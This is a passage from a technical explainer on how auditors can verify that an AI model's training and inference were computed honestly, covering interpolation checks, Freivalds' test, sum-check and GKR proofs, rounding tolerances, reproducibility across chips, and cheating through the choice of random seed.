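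Rizzini and colleagues exclude VFL and VerifyNet from their detailed comparison for two reasons that would also matter to an auditor. First, both checks rely on secrets that only participants receive, so a regulator cannot verify anything, even with a complete record. Second, the checks cover only part of the claim that the server combined the updates correctly. They do not tie the sum to a declared set of participants, or to the data and training behind each gradient. EIFL's public key vector partly addresses the first problem, but it does not link the gradients to the training that produced them.

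The thirteen systems in the comparison use zero-knowledge proofs or secure hardware, which can in principle support any of the seven claims. Rizzini and colleagues judge that verified aggregation is comparatively mature, while verified training is resource-intensive and rarely handles modern models. One hardware-based system, VerifiableFL, offers both, so the two can be compared directly. With four participants training GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, evidence of correct training added 866 seconds per round for each participant, while evidence of correct aggregation added 5 seconds. The design also assumes a type of secure hardware that is not yet generally available.

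Purely cryptographic systems have mostly proved the training of toy models. One of them, zkPPFL, splits the training of a network on 75 samples of flower measurements into 90,000 proofs, one for each sample in each of 1,200 iterations. Several others prove something that is easier to prove than training, such as that an update is not too large or that the resulting model reaches a certain accuracy. A stolen model could pass an accuracy test as easily as one the developer trained.

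### Where checking the sum is still useful

Checking the sum makes sense when several parties train a model together and each trusts its own gradients but not whoever adds them up. Hospitals and banks are the usual examples, but the same would apply to rival companies or governments that pooled their data. Rizzini and colleagues argue that measures such as accuracy do little to settle disputes between organisations that distrust one another, and that these organisations need evidence about the training process. They add that even strong evidence of each participant's training does not protect the final model if the server can combine the updates incorrectly.

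Such partners would have to choose their scheme carefully, because VFL and the dual-server tags fail if one participant helps the server, and a rival might do that. Guo's repaired VeriFL tolerates some collusion. For example, if there are ten parties and recovering a secret requires seven of them, the scheme stays secure when the server colludes with up to three.

Dropouts are harder to deal with. *FOVA* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) points out that a participant the server deliberately excludes looks the same as one that has lost its connection. Any scheme that tolerates dropouts therefore has to accept a weaker guarantee. Partners who fear exclusion might prefer a scheme that stops whenever someone is missing, as VFL does, although any one of them could then block the training.

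A single developer's run also contains sums of gradients, because developers split each batch across many chips, often with several copies of the model running in parallel. An auditor could check these sums with homomorphic hashes, but the sums are a very small part of the computation. If each copy processes 10,000 tokens per step, computing its gradient takes about 60,000 operations per weight, and adding that gradient to the others takes one.

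## Why nonlinear training defeats a single interpolation, and how layer-by-layer proofs answer this

An auditor who wants to verify training has to verify the other 60,000 operations per weight, which produce the gradient. VFL's interpolation can't verify them, because it relies on sums of polynomials keeping the same low degree, and multiplying polynomials raises the degree. The product of two parabolas, for example, has degree 4, so it takes five values to determine instead of three. Training consists mostly of multiplications whose results go into further multiplications.

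### How fast the degree grows

In the one-weight model from the first section, a training step on the example (x, y) replaces w with (1 − 2ηx²)·w + 2ηxy. With x = 2, y = 6 and η = 0.05, this is 0.6w + 1.2, which takes w = 1 to 1.8 as before. After T steps on the same example, the starting weight w₀ has been multiplied by (1 − 2ηx²) T times, so the final weight is a polynomial of degree 2T in x. To recover it by interpolation, a verifier would need its value at 2T + 1 different choices of x. Each value requires a complete run, so checking one run of 50,000 steps would take 100,001 runs.

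This model is an unusually easy case because its update is linear in w. Adding a second weight after the first makes the prediction w₂·w₁·x, and the gradient for w₁ then contains the product w₁·w₂²·x², which has degree 3 in the weights. Each step now triples the degree in the starting weights. After 39 steps the degree is about 4 × 10¹⁸, more than the number of elements in the field with p = 2⁶¹ − 1. Counting roots then gives no protection, since the polynomial could have a root at every point the verifier might pick.

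Depth has the same effect within one step. If a network has L layers and each squares its inputs, the output has degree 2ᴸ in the data. With 60 layers, the degree is about half the size of the same field, so the root-counting bound allows a false result to pass up to about half the time.

Real networks also use functions that are not polynomials. ReLU, a common one, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. No polynomial over the real numbers can do this, because it would have infinitely many roots without being zero everywhere. In a finite field of p elements, some polynomial does match ReLU at every point, but its degree is too high to help. If the upper half of the field represents the negative numbers, this polynomial has more than p/2 roots and therefore a degree above p/2. Softmax, which language models use to turn scores into probabilities, involves exponentials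 and division.

### Lagrange coded computing: interpolation for polynomial functions

*Lagrange Coded Computing* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2018) extended interpolation from sums to any polynomial function f. A coordinator wants to apply f to K inputs and has many workers, some of them slow and some dishonest. It runs a polynomial u of degree K − 1 through the inputs and gives each worker the value of u at a different point. Each worker applies f to its value. If f has degree d, the correct answers all lie on the polynomial f(u(z)), which has degree d(K − 1), so d(K − 1) + 1 correct answers determine it. The coordinator needs two more workers for each one that may lie and one more for each that may never reply.

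Suppose the coordinator wants the squares of 3 and 5. It uses the line u(z) = 2z + 1, which equals 3 at z = 1 and 5 at z = 2, and gives each of five workers one of its values at z = 3 to 7 to square. These values are 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15, and their squares are 49, 81, 121, 169 and 225. If the third worker returns 120, the parabola 4z² + 4z + 1 still passes through the other four answers. Any other parabola meets it at two points at most, so it can match at most two correct answers and the false one. The coordinator can therefore identify the right parabola and compute its values at z = 1 and z = 2, which are 9 and 25. Giving each square to three workers and taking the majority would have required six workers. For 100 inputs and one liar, interpolation requires 201 workers and majority voting requires 300.

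A higher degree removes this advantage. For a network of ten squaring layers, d is 1,024, and 100 inputs would need 101,377 correct answers. Yu and colleagues avoided the problem by testing their scheme on linear regression, with 40 workers. The gradient has degree 2 in the data, and the coordinator decoded it, updated the weights and started afresh at each of the 100 iterations, so the degree never rose above 2. Their scheme ran 6.8 to 13.4 times faster than one without coding because it didn't have to wait for slow machines, and no worker in the test cheated.

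In an audit, one developer controls all the workers. Lagrange coding exposes wrong answers by comparing them with right ones, so it can't detect errors if every answer is wrong in a consistent way. In the example, a single party behind all five workers could return 50, 82, 122, 170 and 226. These values lie on 4z² + 4z + 2, so the coordinator would decode 10 and 26 and detect no error. The auditor needs a test that can catch a single lying prover without correct answers from other workers.

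### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

Freivalds' check of a claimed product C = A·B, introduced in the first section, is such a test. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the prover returns 51 instead of 50. The verifier draws a random column, say v = (2, 3), and computes B·v = (28, 38) and then A·(B·v) = (104, 236). The prover's C gives C·v = (104, 239), so the verifier rejects it.

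If a row of C contains errors e₁ and e₂, it passes only when e₁v₁ + e₂v₂ = 0. This is the same hidden linear test that the dual-server scheme applied to sums, with v as the secret key. Participants in that scheme relied on tags made by people they trusted, but here the verifier calculates its own reference value from A and B, so a linear test can check a function that isn't linear. If the verifier draws every entry of v independently from a field with q elements, a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/q, as *Secure Private and Adaptive Matrix Multiplication Beyond the Singleton Bound* (2021) states.

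As in the earlier checks, the prover must not know v while it can still change its answer. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) therefore has the checking module freeze A, B and the claimed C before it picks v. If the verifier can keep v secret, it can reuse v, as *Slalom* (2018) does when checking a neural network's calculations done by an untrusted chip. The chance of missing an error then grows at most in proportion to the number of uses.

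*Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports timings of Freivalds' check on three kinds of chip, with ten random columns per check. As the tables grew, the time needed to check a product, relative to the time needed to compute it, fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the tables' width. The check saved less time with the low-precision numbers common in training, because AI chips have special circuits for multiplying large square tables, and the check's thin tables use those circuits poorly.

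### Three products per layer

In a layer with weights W, the forward pass computes the outputs Z = X·W, where X holds the layer's inputs, with one row per token. The backward pass starts from G, which lists how small changes in Z would affect the loss, and computes two more products. Xᵀ·G is the gradient for the weights, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns, and G·Wᵀ goes back to the preceding layer. In the one-weight model, X is 2 and W is 1, so Z is 2 and G is −2 · (6 − 2) = −8. Xᵀ·G is then −16, the gradient from the first section. The estimate of six operations per weight per token comes from these three products.

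Freivalds' check can therefore cover most of the arithmetic in training. For a layer with 10,000 inputs, 10,000 outputs and a batch of 10,000 tokens, checking the three matrix products takes about 1/3,300 as many operations as computing them.

The check saves work only when the batch is large. When a matrix multiplies a single column, as happens when a language model writes text one token at a time, the check takes as much computation as the multiplication. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using an encoded copy of each weight matrix. Preparing the copy takes about two minutes of processor time for a matrix with 16,384 rows, which is worthwhile if the weights never change. In training they change at every step, but training doesn't need the copy because it processes many tokens at once.

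Maverick also shows how a verifier can handle the nonlinear operations between matrix products. The server sends the result of every product, and the user's computer checks these results and repeats the nonlinear operations, which take little compute. Qwen3-32B, a model with public weights, requires 257 products per token. A laptop and a desktop generated text 81 to 270 times faster this way than by running the model themselves.

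An auditor could check a training run the same way if the developer handed over the weights, the data and all the intermediate results. With a million tokens per batch and 60 layers of the size above, the outputs Z alone would be 6 × 10¹¹ numbers per step. A developer unwilling to disclose all this could instead prove that the check succeeded. *VeriML* (2019) does this by building Freivalds' check into a cryptographic proof about training, so the proof has to cover only about n² multiplications per matrix product instead of n³.

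### Sum-check: shrinking a long sum to one point

The sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992, goes further and leaves the verifier very little to compute. It proves that a long list of terms adds up to a stated total when a low-degree polynomial generates the terms. Every entry of a matrix product is a sum of this kind.

For example, a prover claims that the row (1, 2, 3, 4) times the column (2, 1, 1, 0) is 7. If we number the four positions in binary as 00, 01, 10 and 11, and call the two digits x₁ and x₂, the row becomes 1 + 2x₁ + x₂ and the column becomes 2 − x₁ − x₂. Each polynomial is its list's multilinear extension, which *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) defines as the only polynomial that has degree at most 1 in each variable and matches the list wherever all variables are 0 or 1. This is another form of interpolation, but it turns a list of a million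 entries into a polynomial in 20 variables, each of degree 1, where Lagrange's formula in one variable would give degree 999,999.

The protocol then settles one variable at a time:

1. The prover adds up the terms for both values of x₂, leaves x₁ open, and sends the result, s₁(X) = 4 + 3X − 4X². The verifier checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 4 + 3 = 7.
2. The verifier draws a random value for x₁, say 3. Since s₁(3) = −23, the prover now has to show that the terms with x₁ = 3 add up to −23.
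3. The prover sends the terms for x₁ = 3 with x₂ open, s₂(X) = −7 − 8X − X². The verifier checks that s₂(0) + s₂(1) = −7 − 16 = −23.
4. The verifier draws 5 for x₂ and gets s₂(5) = −72. At the point (3, 5) the row's polynomial is 12 and the column's is −6, and their product is indeed −72.

A prover who claims a total of 8 has to start with a different polynomial, such as 4 + 4X − 4X², or the first check fails. At X = 3 this gives −20, so the prover must then defend −20 as the value of a sum that is really −23. The false claim goes undetected only if the verifier draws a value at which the false polynomial agrees with the true one. Two different parabolas agree at two points at most, so the prover's chance of escaping detection is at most 2/p per round. A list of a million entries takes 20 rounds, and with p = 2⁶¹ − 1 the total chance is below one in 50 quadrillion.

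To check a product C = A·B, the verifier asks for the value of C's multilinear extension at a random point (u, v). This must equal the sum of A(u, j)·B(j, v) over all j, a single sum however many entries C has. At the end of the check, the verifier needs one value of A's extension and one of B's. It can get them without seeing the matrices, because some commitment schemes let a prover show the value of a committed polynomial at one point and keep the rest hidden. The prover's other messages still reveal a little, so systems for secret models add random masks. Solberg's Sable, which proves that a language model produced a given text, has no such masks, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights of a closed model.

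### GKR: carrying a claim back through the layers

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's 2008 GKR protocol chains sum-checks together. It starts with a claim about a computation's output and reduces it to a claim about the layer before, repeating this step until it reaches a claim about the input, which the verifier can check directly.

With inputs 3 and 5, two squaring layers give first 9 and 25, then 81 and 625. The multilinear extensions of the three lists are 3 + 2z, 9 + 16z and 81 + 544z. The verifier, who knows the inputs and has the claimed outputs, picks a random z, say 2, and finds that the output polynomial equals 1,169 there. At z = 2, Lagrange's formula for the points 0 and 1 has multipliers −1 and 2, so the correct value is −1 · 9² + 2 · 25² = 1,169. Both terms of this sum come from the middle layer, and one round of sum-check reduces the claim about the sum to a claim about that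 layer's polynomial at a single point. The prover sends the polynomial (3X − 1)(9 + 16X)², multiplied out. The verifier draws X = 4, and the prover states that the middle layer's polynomial equals 73 there. This fits, because the polynomial the prover sent equals 11 · 73² at X = 4.

The rest of the check doesn't involve the outputs, but the prover still has to justify the 73. At z = 4 the multipliers are −3 and 4, and −3 · 3² + 4 · 5² = 73. In another round, the verifier draws 6, which reduces the claim about 73 to the claim that the input polynomial equals 15 at 6. The verifier computes 3 + 2 · 6 = 15 and accepts.

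The outputs have degree 4 in the inputs, but the verifier handled only polynomials of degree 3 or less, and adding layers would not change that. For 60 squaring layers with a million values each, the chances of missing a false claim add up to about 60 × 20 × 3/p, or less than two in a quadrillion with p = 2⁶¹ − 1. Testing the single polynomial of degree 2⁶⁰ instead could miss a false claim half the time. GKR works layer by layer within a network, much as Yu and colleagues' coordinator worked iteration by iteration, settling each gradient before going on to the next.

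Most computations combine two different values from the layer before (Das, Gupta et al., 2026, *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*). Fixed polynomials then describe which values each addition and multiplication uses, and every sum-check ends with claims about the previous layer at two points instead of one. Checking both separately would double the number of claims at each layer. GKR instead draws a line through the two points and continues with one claim at a random point on that line.

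*SafetyNets* (2017) used layer-by-layer sum-checks to verify the answers of a neural network that used squaring in place of ReLU. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the approach to training. In their system, Kaizen, the prover makes a GKR-style proof for each gradient-descent step and merges it with the proof of the previous steps. The final proof covers every step, and its length doesn't depend on the number of steps, though the prover's work still grows with each one.

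*zkDL* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2023) connects the steps differently. The prover commits to the old weights, new weights and gradients of every step, and to the values on either side of each ReLU. Each piece of the computation then starts and ends at committed values, so the pieces can be handled in any order. The prover stacks matrix products of the same shape from many layers and steps into one large table and proves them all with one sum-check. The new weights of step 10 are the old weights of step 11, so the commitments also prevent the prover from changing the weights between steps.

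### ReLU and softmax

Sum-check needs polynomials, and ReLU isn't one. Sun and colleagues' solution, zkReLU, has the prover supply extra numbers that make ReLU easy to check. For every value z that enters a ReLU, the prover commits to the binary digits of z, including one for the sign. With four digits, worth −8, 4, 2 and 1, the number 6 is 0110 and −5 is 1011. If b₃ is the sign digit, a the output of the ReLU, and g the gradient arriving from the layer above, the prover has to show that

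- b·(b − 1) = 0 for every digit b, so each is 0 or 1;
- −8b₃ + 4b₂ + 2b₁ + b₀ = z;
- a = (1 − b₃)·z;
- the gradient passed back is (1 − b₃)·g.

For z = 6, the output is 6 and the gradient passes through unchanged; for z = −5, both are zero. Sum-check can handle these equations because none has a degree above 2, but the prover must commit to a digit for every bit of every value.

To pass −5 through the ReLU as if it were positive, a dishonest prover would have to set b₃ to 0 and make −5 out of 4, 2 and 1, which is impossible with ordinary numbers. In the field with 11 elements, however, −5 and 6 are the same number, so the digits 0110 would pass. Every value therefore has to stay small compared with p. This takes some care in Sable, whose field has about 2³¹ elements because small numbers make the prover faster. Solberg notes that a wide layer's sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit numbers can already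 reach 2²⁹.

Digits don't help much with exponentials, so for softmax most systems use a lookup table. The table lists every permitted input with its rounded output, and the prover shows that each pair it used is in the table. In LogUp, the method Solberg uses, the prover states how often it used each entry, and the verifier compares two sums of fractions. Suppose the table contains 0, 1, 4 and 9, and the prover used 1 once and 4 twice. Then

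1/(X − 1) + 1/(X − 4) + 1/(X − 4) = 1/(X − 1) + 2/(X − 4),

with one fraction per use on the left and one per table entry on the right. If the prover had used 5, the left side would contain 1/(X − 5), which no combination of table entries could match, and a comparison at a random X would almost certainly expose it. For a table of inputs and outputs, random multipliers first combine each pair into a single number. The prover adds up the fractions layer by layer, in a tree, and proves the total with GKR.

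A prover can still pass this check by using a false value exactly p times. If that value is 5, those uses add p/(X − 5) to the left side, which is zero in a field with p elements. Running a text of 16,384 tokens through a model with 32 billion weights takes about 7 × 10¹¹ lookups, and p is only about 2 × 10⁹, so Solberg splits the lookups into groups of at most 2³⁰, which is less than p.

Training adds little new here. Once a proof has established the softmax outputs, the backward pass through softmax only adds and multiplies those outputs and the incoming gradients. Other nonlinear functions may need an extra table for their derivatives. Even so, the largest demonstrations cover only the forward pass. Sable and FlashProve, the system in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), both prove the text a model generates. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues,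 2026) works back from a language model's last layer to its first, using sum-checks for the matrix products and tables for softmax. The paper calls the result a proof of training, but it is an outcome proof. It shows how well the committed weights predict text that the auditor chose afterwards, and involves no gradients or updates.

### What remains of the interpolation check

These proofs rely on the same principle as VFL's test, that two different low-degree polynomials rarely agree at a random point. They apply it to thousands of small identities, one round at a time, whereas VFL applied it once to the whole computation. They still use Lagrange's formula in the multilinear extensions, but not to reconstruct the final result.

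A sum-check verifier doesn't need secret points. It can announce each random value as soon as the prover has sent the polynomial that value will test, whereas VFL's participants had to hide their points from the server for as long as the scheme was in use. Provers commonly derive the random values from a hash of everything they have sent so far, much as EIFL does, so the auditor doesn't have to be present. Anyone can check the finished proof later, which a regulator could not do with VFL.

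The proofs also no longer rely on participants to supply correct gradients. A proof of the layer's three products ties the gradient to the committed example, so it would stop the developer who invented gradients of −7 and −13 to reach a stolen weight of 3. The attempt would fail at the first step, because the example x = 2, y = 6 gives a gradient of −16 at w = 1. To get the stolen weight accepted, the developer would have to find data on which honest training arrives at 3.

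## Rounding and differences between machines

The checks described so far all end by comparing two numbers in a finite field, where arithmetic is exact, so any difference means the claim is false. The chips that train models use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest, so an honestly computed answer can fail the same test.

Double precision, a common 64-bit format, keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. Just above 10¹⁶, the numbers it can represent are 2 apart, so 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds back to 10¹⁶. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore change the result: (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, but (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Training mostly uses coarser formats. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 8 binary digits, 256 + 1 rounds to 256.

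A verifier of such arithmetic has to accept small differences, which lets a dishonest prover make changes within that tolerance. In the VFL example, participants computed F(3) as 3 · F(4) − 3 · F(5) + F(6). Suppose rounding can shift each of the server's three sums by up to 0.001. An honest server's F(3) could then be off by 0.007, so participants must tolerate that much. A dishonest server can then add 0.002 to any one of the sums and always pass, although exact arithmetic would expose a change to a single sum. Adding it to F(6) raises the gradient sum by 0.018. Rounding errors tend to cancel over many rounds, but a dishonest server can push every weight in the same direction each time.

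VFL avoids this by converting gradients to whole numbers. In VCD-FL, Gao and colleagues interpolate through real numbers and normalise the check values to improve accuracy. They divide each participant's random check values by the largest in absolute value, so that all lie between −1 and 1, and leave the gradients unchanged. Without this step, a polynomial through a gradient entry of 0.01 and a check value of 10¹⁶ would have such large coefficients that rounding them could erase the gradient entry. Normalising reduces the rounding errors but does not remove them.

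### Proving a rounded copy

Proof systems usually avoid the problem by scaling all values and rounding them to integers, which fit into a finite field. With a scale of 1,000, the weight 1.8 becomes 1,800. The one-weight model from the first section goes from 1 to 1.8, 2.28, 2.568 and 2.7408 in four steps, and the last value has one more decimal place than this scale can represent. In integers, the fourth step multiplies the learning rate, 50, by the gradient, −3,456. The result, −172,800, has been scaled twice, so the prover divides it by 1,000 and rounds to −173, which makes the new weight 2,741. The proof then has to show that the prover rounded correctly, meaning that the remainder is small enough. The elements of a finite field have no natural order by size, so the proof has to use binary digits for this check, as it did for ReLU.

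The proof shows that an integer calculation gives 2.741, but the developer's chips computed about 2.7408. Although the gap shrinks with further training in this model, such gaps can grow in a large network until the two runs produce different models. The proof would then describe a rounded copy of the run, and the copy's final weights would not match the model in use. A developer could instead do all its training in the proof system's integer arithmetic and release that model, but it would lose much of the speed of chips designed for floating-point formats.

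The prover could also prove every rounding decision inside the floating-point operations. DeStefano, Golub and colleagues estimate in *Spain* (2026) that doing this for GPT-2 reading 32 tokens would take about 22.6 billion equations and 45 hours of proving. The calculation itself normally takes less than half a second.

### Sum-check with a tolerance

*Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, Eurocrypt 2026) describes a version of the protocol in which both parties can calculate approximately. In each round, the verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) is within a tolerance δ of the current claim, rather than exactly equal to it.

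This allows an attack that is useless against the exact protocol. In the earlier sum-check example, the true total was 7 and the honest first message was 4 + 3X − 4X². A prover who claims 8 can send 4.5 + 3X − 4X², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 8. This polynomial exceeds the honest one by 0.5 everywhere, so the next claim is off by only 0.5 whatever random value the verifier draws. Repeating this in the next round reduces the error to 0.25. In a finite field the prover gains nothing, since a claim that is off by any amount is still false. But with a tolerance of one millionth, an initial error of 1 shrinks to within the tolerance after twenty rounds.

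The tolerance therefore has to be far smaller than the errors the verifier wants to catch. Counting roots can't say how much smaller, because a polynomial can be close to zero everywhere without having any roots nearby. Bitan and colleagues rely instead on a result from approximation theory: a low-degree polynomial that is large somewhere can be tiny on only a small part of its range. Suppose the sum has v variables of degree d, and the verifier draws its random values from a set of size |S|. A claim that is off by Δ then passes with probability at most

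vd/|S| + 2ᵛ · ((v + 1)δ/Δ)^(1/c).

The term vd/|S| also appears in the exact protocol, and the rest comes from the tolerance. The number c is about 3d if the random values are real and about 2d if they are complex numbers of absolute value 1, so complex values need less precision.

In Bitan and colleagues' worked example, a prover shows that two lists of about a billion numbers each are uncorrelated. To catch a false claim half the time, δ must be 111 binary digits finer than Δ. With 227 digits and a larger set of random values, the chance of missing a false claim falls below one in a billion. Bitan and colleagues note that two extra 64-bit words can hold the 111 digits, but double precision has only 53 digits in total, and training formats have fewer.

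The attack gets easier if the prover derives the random values from a hash of its own messages, which lets a regulator check the proof later. The prover can then try many messages in each round and keep one that leads to a helpful value. Bitan and colleagues show that if the live protocol has v rounds and misses a false claim with probability ε, each try has a roughly ε^(2/v) chance of making enough progress in that round. For 30 rounds and an ε of one in a trillion, that is about one in six, so a few tries per round would be enough. Such a proof needs far more precision if no auditor is present to choose the random values.

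### Approximate GKR

In November 2026, Das and colleagues extended the method from single sums to GKR, which handles whole layered computations. Their guarantee compares the claimed output with the exact result, meaning the result without any rounding, and uses two thresholds, Δ₀ and a larger one, Δ. An honest prover always passes if the output is within Δ₀ of the exact result. If the output is more than Δ away, any prover fails except with a small, stated probability. Between the thresholds there is no guarantee. To be sure of passing, an honest prover therefore has to be accurate to within Δ₀, even though the proof can only show accuracy to within Δ.

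The main obstacle was the step in which GKR draws a line through two points and continues at a random point on it. On the unit circle, every power of a point has size 1, so errors in the coefficients don't grow, but the random point can lie far from the circle. For example, the line through 1 and i also passes through −2 + 3i, whose tenth power has size 371,293. An error of one millionth in the coefficient of X¹⁰ would become an error of 0.37.

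Das and colleagues keep every point on the unit circle. They label the gates (the individual additions and multiplications) with complex roots of unity, which are evenly spaced points on the circle such as 1, i, −1 and −i. When two claims a and b about a layer remain, the verifier draws a random root of unity λ and continues with the single claim a + λb. The prover must state a and b before it learns λ, so it can rarely make their errors cancel.

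Das and colleagues set the error thresholds by working backward from the last check, at the input. There the verifier does the calculation itself and accepts if the final claim is within 5Δ₀ of its result. They work out how large an error must be one round earlier to still exceed 5Δ₀ at the end with high probability, then repeat this for each earlier round, back to the output. The threshold at the output must be no larger than Δ, which determines how small Δ₀ has to be.

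Each round multiplies the threshold by some factor, so the number of digits needed grows roughly in proportion to the depth of the computation. For 60 layers of a million gates each, Das and colleagues' formulas give about 3,600 rounds and about 32 binary digits per round, or more than 100,000 digits per number, even if the verifier only needs to catch false claims half the time. They prove only that this precision is sufficient, so less may be enough. By comparison, exact GKR handled a computation of similar size with numbers of 61 binary digits.

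Another difficulty with fitting training into this framework is that an honest run may be far from the exact result after thousands of steps in a low-precision format. The developer would have to prove each step separately, starting from the rounded weights of the step before, and each step would have its own allowance for rounding error. If a prover can shift a weight by one millionth per step without being caught, the total shift can reach 0.05 over 50,000 steps, which is larger than many weights in language models.

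Das and colleagues' circuits can only add and multiply, so ReLU and softmax would need polynomial substitutes. Das and colleagues report no software or measurements. Their zero-knowledge version hides the prover's secret inputs, but its messages are about as long as those inputs. For a training run, the inputs would include the whole dataset.

### Square roots in place of digits

DeStefano and colleagues do have working software that handles nonpolynomial operations. Their system, Spain, writes a computation as equations that need to hold only to within some ε. For a ReLU with input x and output z, the prover supplies two extra numbers, s and t, and shows that

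- s² ≈ z − x;
- t² ≈ z;
- (z − x) · z ≈ 0.

Squares of ordinary numbers are never negative, so z must be at least x and at least 0, and the last equation makes z equal to x or 0. For x = −5, the output is 0 and s is √5. This takes three equations, however many digits the numbers have. It would fail in a finite field, because negative numbers can have square roots there. Modulo 11, −2 is the same as 9, the square of 3. Spain still runs an exact sum-check in a finite field, but the prover must commit to ordinary fractions before the verifier picks the prime, so the prover can't choose values that work only for that prime.

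The prover adds up the squared errors of all the equations and proves that the total is correct. If the total is at most ε², no single error exceeds ε. An honest prover's small errors add up too, so with 67 million equations it has to keep each error below about ε/8,000 to be sure of passing.

For GPT-2 reading 32 tokens, Spain needs 42 million equations and takes 750 seconds to produce a proof, about 11,000 times as long as running the model. Verification takes 78 seconds, so at this size an auditor with the weights could check the result faster by running the model. Spain isn't zero-knowledge. DeStefano and colleagues tested it on running a trained model, not on training one.

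### Why the same program gives different bits

An auditor who repeats a calculation instead of asking for a proof also has to deal with rounding. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which documents a training run designed for outside audits, distinguishes determinism from bitwise reproducibility. A deterministic program gives the same result every time on the same machine, while a bitwise reproducible one gives the same result, down to the last bit, on different kinds of hardware. Most machine-learning software has a setting for determinism, but reproducibility is harder to achieve.

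Results differ mainly because the additions happen in different orders. A graphics chip splits a long sum among thousands of small processors and combines their partial sums. Different chips split the work differently, and delays in fetching data from memory can change the order. Compilers may also translate the same operation into different instructions on different chips. *Verde* (2025) adds that even on one chip, storing a table differently can change the order of operations.

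The effects build up during training. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained an image classifier with 23 million weights and fine-tuned GPT-2 on three types of Nvidia chip. They used the same software, data order and random numbers. Repeated runs on one type of chip matched exactly, but the weights from different types of chip drifted further apart as training continued.

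### Recording the rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues calculate in 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after every layer. Results from different chips disagree only in the last few digits, so rounding usually removes the difference. It fails when the two results lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If we round to whole numbers, for example, 2.4999 becomes 2 and 2.5001 becomes 3. The trainer therefore logs whether it rounded each value up or down, and the auditor rounds the same way.

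Copying the trainer's rounding direction can also cause errors. If the trainer gets 2.0001 and rounds down to 2, an auditor who gets 1.9999 and also rounds down ends up with 1. For values this close to a representable number, the trainer writes "ignore" in the log, and the auditor rounds as usual.

With this method, every pairing of the three chip types produced identical weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The compressed log took up 96 MB per step for the image classifier and 20 MB for GPT-2. The auditor needed 20 to 25 of the recorded decisions per step, fewer than one in ten million, but the trainer couldn't tell in advance which ones.

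A large run would need much more extra computing time and storage. AI chips are far slower at 64-bit arithmetic than at the low-precision formats developers prefer, and the log grows with the number of values each layer produces. A model with 60 layers, 10,000 outputs per layer and a million tokens per batch would produce about 240 GB of log per step before compression, or 12 million GB over 50,000 steps.

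A trainer could also tamper with the log. If it knows which chip the auditor will use, it can find the values near a boundary and choose the roundings that lead to a model it prefers. Srivastava and colleagues expect this to achieve little, because every model the trainer can reach this way still comes from the declared data and settings. In their tests, differences between chips changed the model much less than reordering the data did. They leave two things to future work: a full analysis, and training spread over many chips, which is how developers train all large models.

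### Making the results match from the start

Later systems control the order of additions, so they need no log. *Verde* includes a library, RepOps, that rewrites common operations so that every chip performs the additions in the same order. *OPEN-1B* comes with software for repeating any step of its training run on Nvidia chips, Apple chips or ordinary processors.

*CertiSum* (November 2026) makes the order of addition irrelevant for most sums. It uses MXFP4, a format in which each number has only four bits and shares a scale with its neighbours. Before scaling, the possible sizes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so every product of two such numbers is a multiple of 0.25. A chip that adds these products in a 32-bit format has 24 binary digits for the total. If the running total always fits, the chip never rounds, and every order gives the same answer. Different scales can spread the products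 over too wide a range, so *CertiSum* checks each sum beforehand and uses a slower exact method if rounding is possible.

In *CertiSum*, training states matched bit for bit between AMD and Nvidia chips, and between different ways of dividing the work among chips. This fills the gap that Srivastava and colleagues left for distributed training. The *CertiSum* method was often faster than ordinary training in bfloat16, so exact matching no longer has to slow a developer down.

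The developer has to adopt such a system before the run starts, because an auditor can't make an ordinary run reproducible afterwards. *OVIG* requires less of the developer. Like OPFL, it tolerates differences up to a limit measured on honest runs, and it is not designed to catch every deviation within that limit. Bitwise matching gives a dishonest developer no such margin, because the auditor can reject a step if a single bit differs.

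## Random choices and the training data

Even on chips whose arithmetic matches bit for bit, two runs on the same data can produce different models, because training programs make random choices. They start from random weights and shuffle the examples into batches. Many also use dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step.

Unlike rounding differences between chips, these choices are easy to reproduce. The program generates them all from a short seed, as VFL's participants did with their masks. An auditor who knows the seed can therefore repeat every choice, and a proof of training can include the choices like any other calculation. However, whoever picks the seed can influence the result.

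### Picking the seed after seeing the results

Suppose the one-weight model trains on six examples with x = 2. Three have y = 6, which a weight of 3 fits, and three have y = 2, which a weight of 1 fits. With η = 0.05, an example with y = 6 changes w to 0.6w + 1.2, and one with y = 2 changes it to 0.6w + 0.4. Each step shrinks the effect of the steps before it, so later examples affect the final weight more. Starting from w = 1, the final weight averages 1.95 over all possible orders. It ends at 2.57 if the three examples with y = 6 come last and 1.34 if they come first.

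The two kinds of example can come in 20 different orders. A developer who wants a high weight can try seeds until the examples with y = 6 come last, which takes about 20 attempts, and report only that seed. The auditor would find balanced data, an order that matches the seed, and six correct steps.

Choosing the initial weights helps a cheating developer even more. A developer who has stolen the weight 3 can declare it as the random starting point and train on the example x = 2, y = 6. The model already fits this example, so the gradient is zero and the weight stays at 3 however many steps the developer claims. The auditor could test whether the initial weights look random, but Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, warn that such tests are loose enough for an attacker to evade.

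### Drawing the seed jointly

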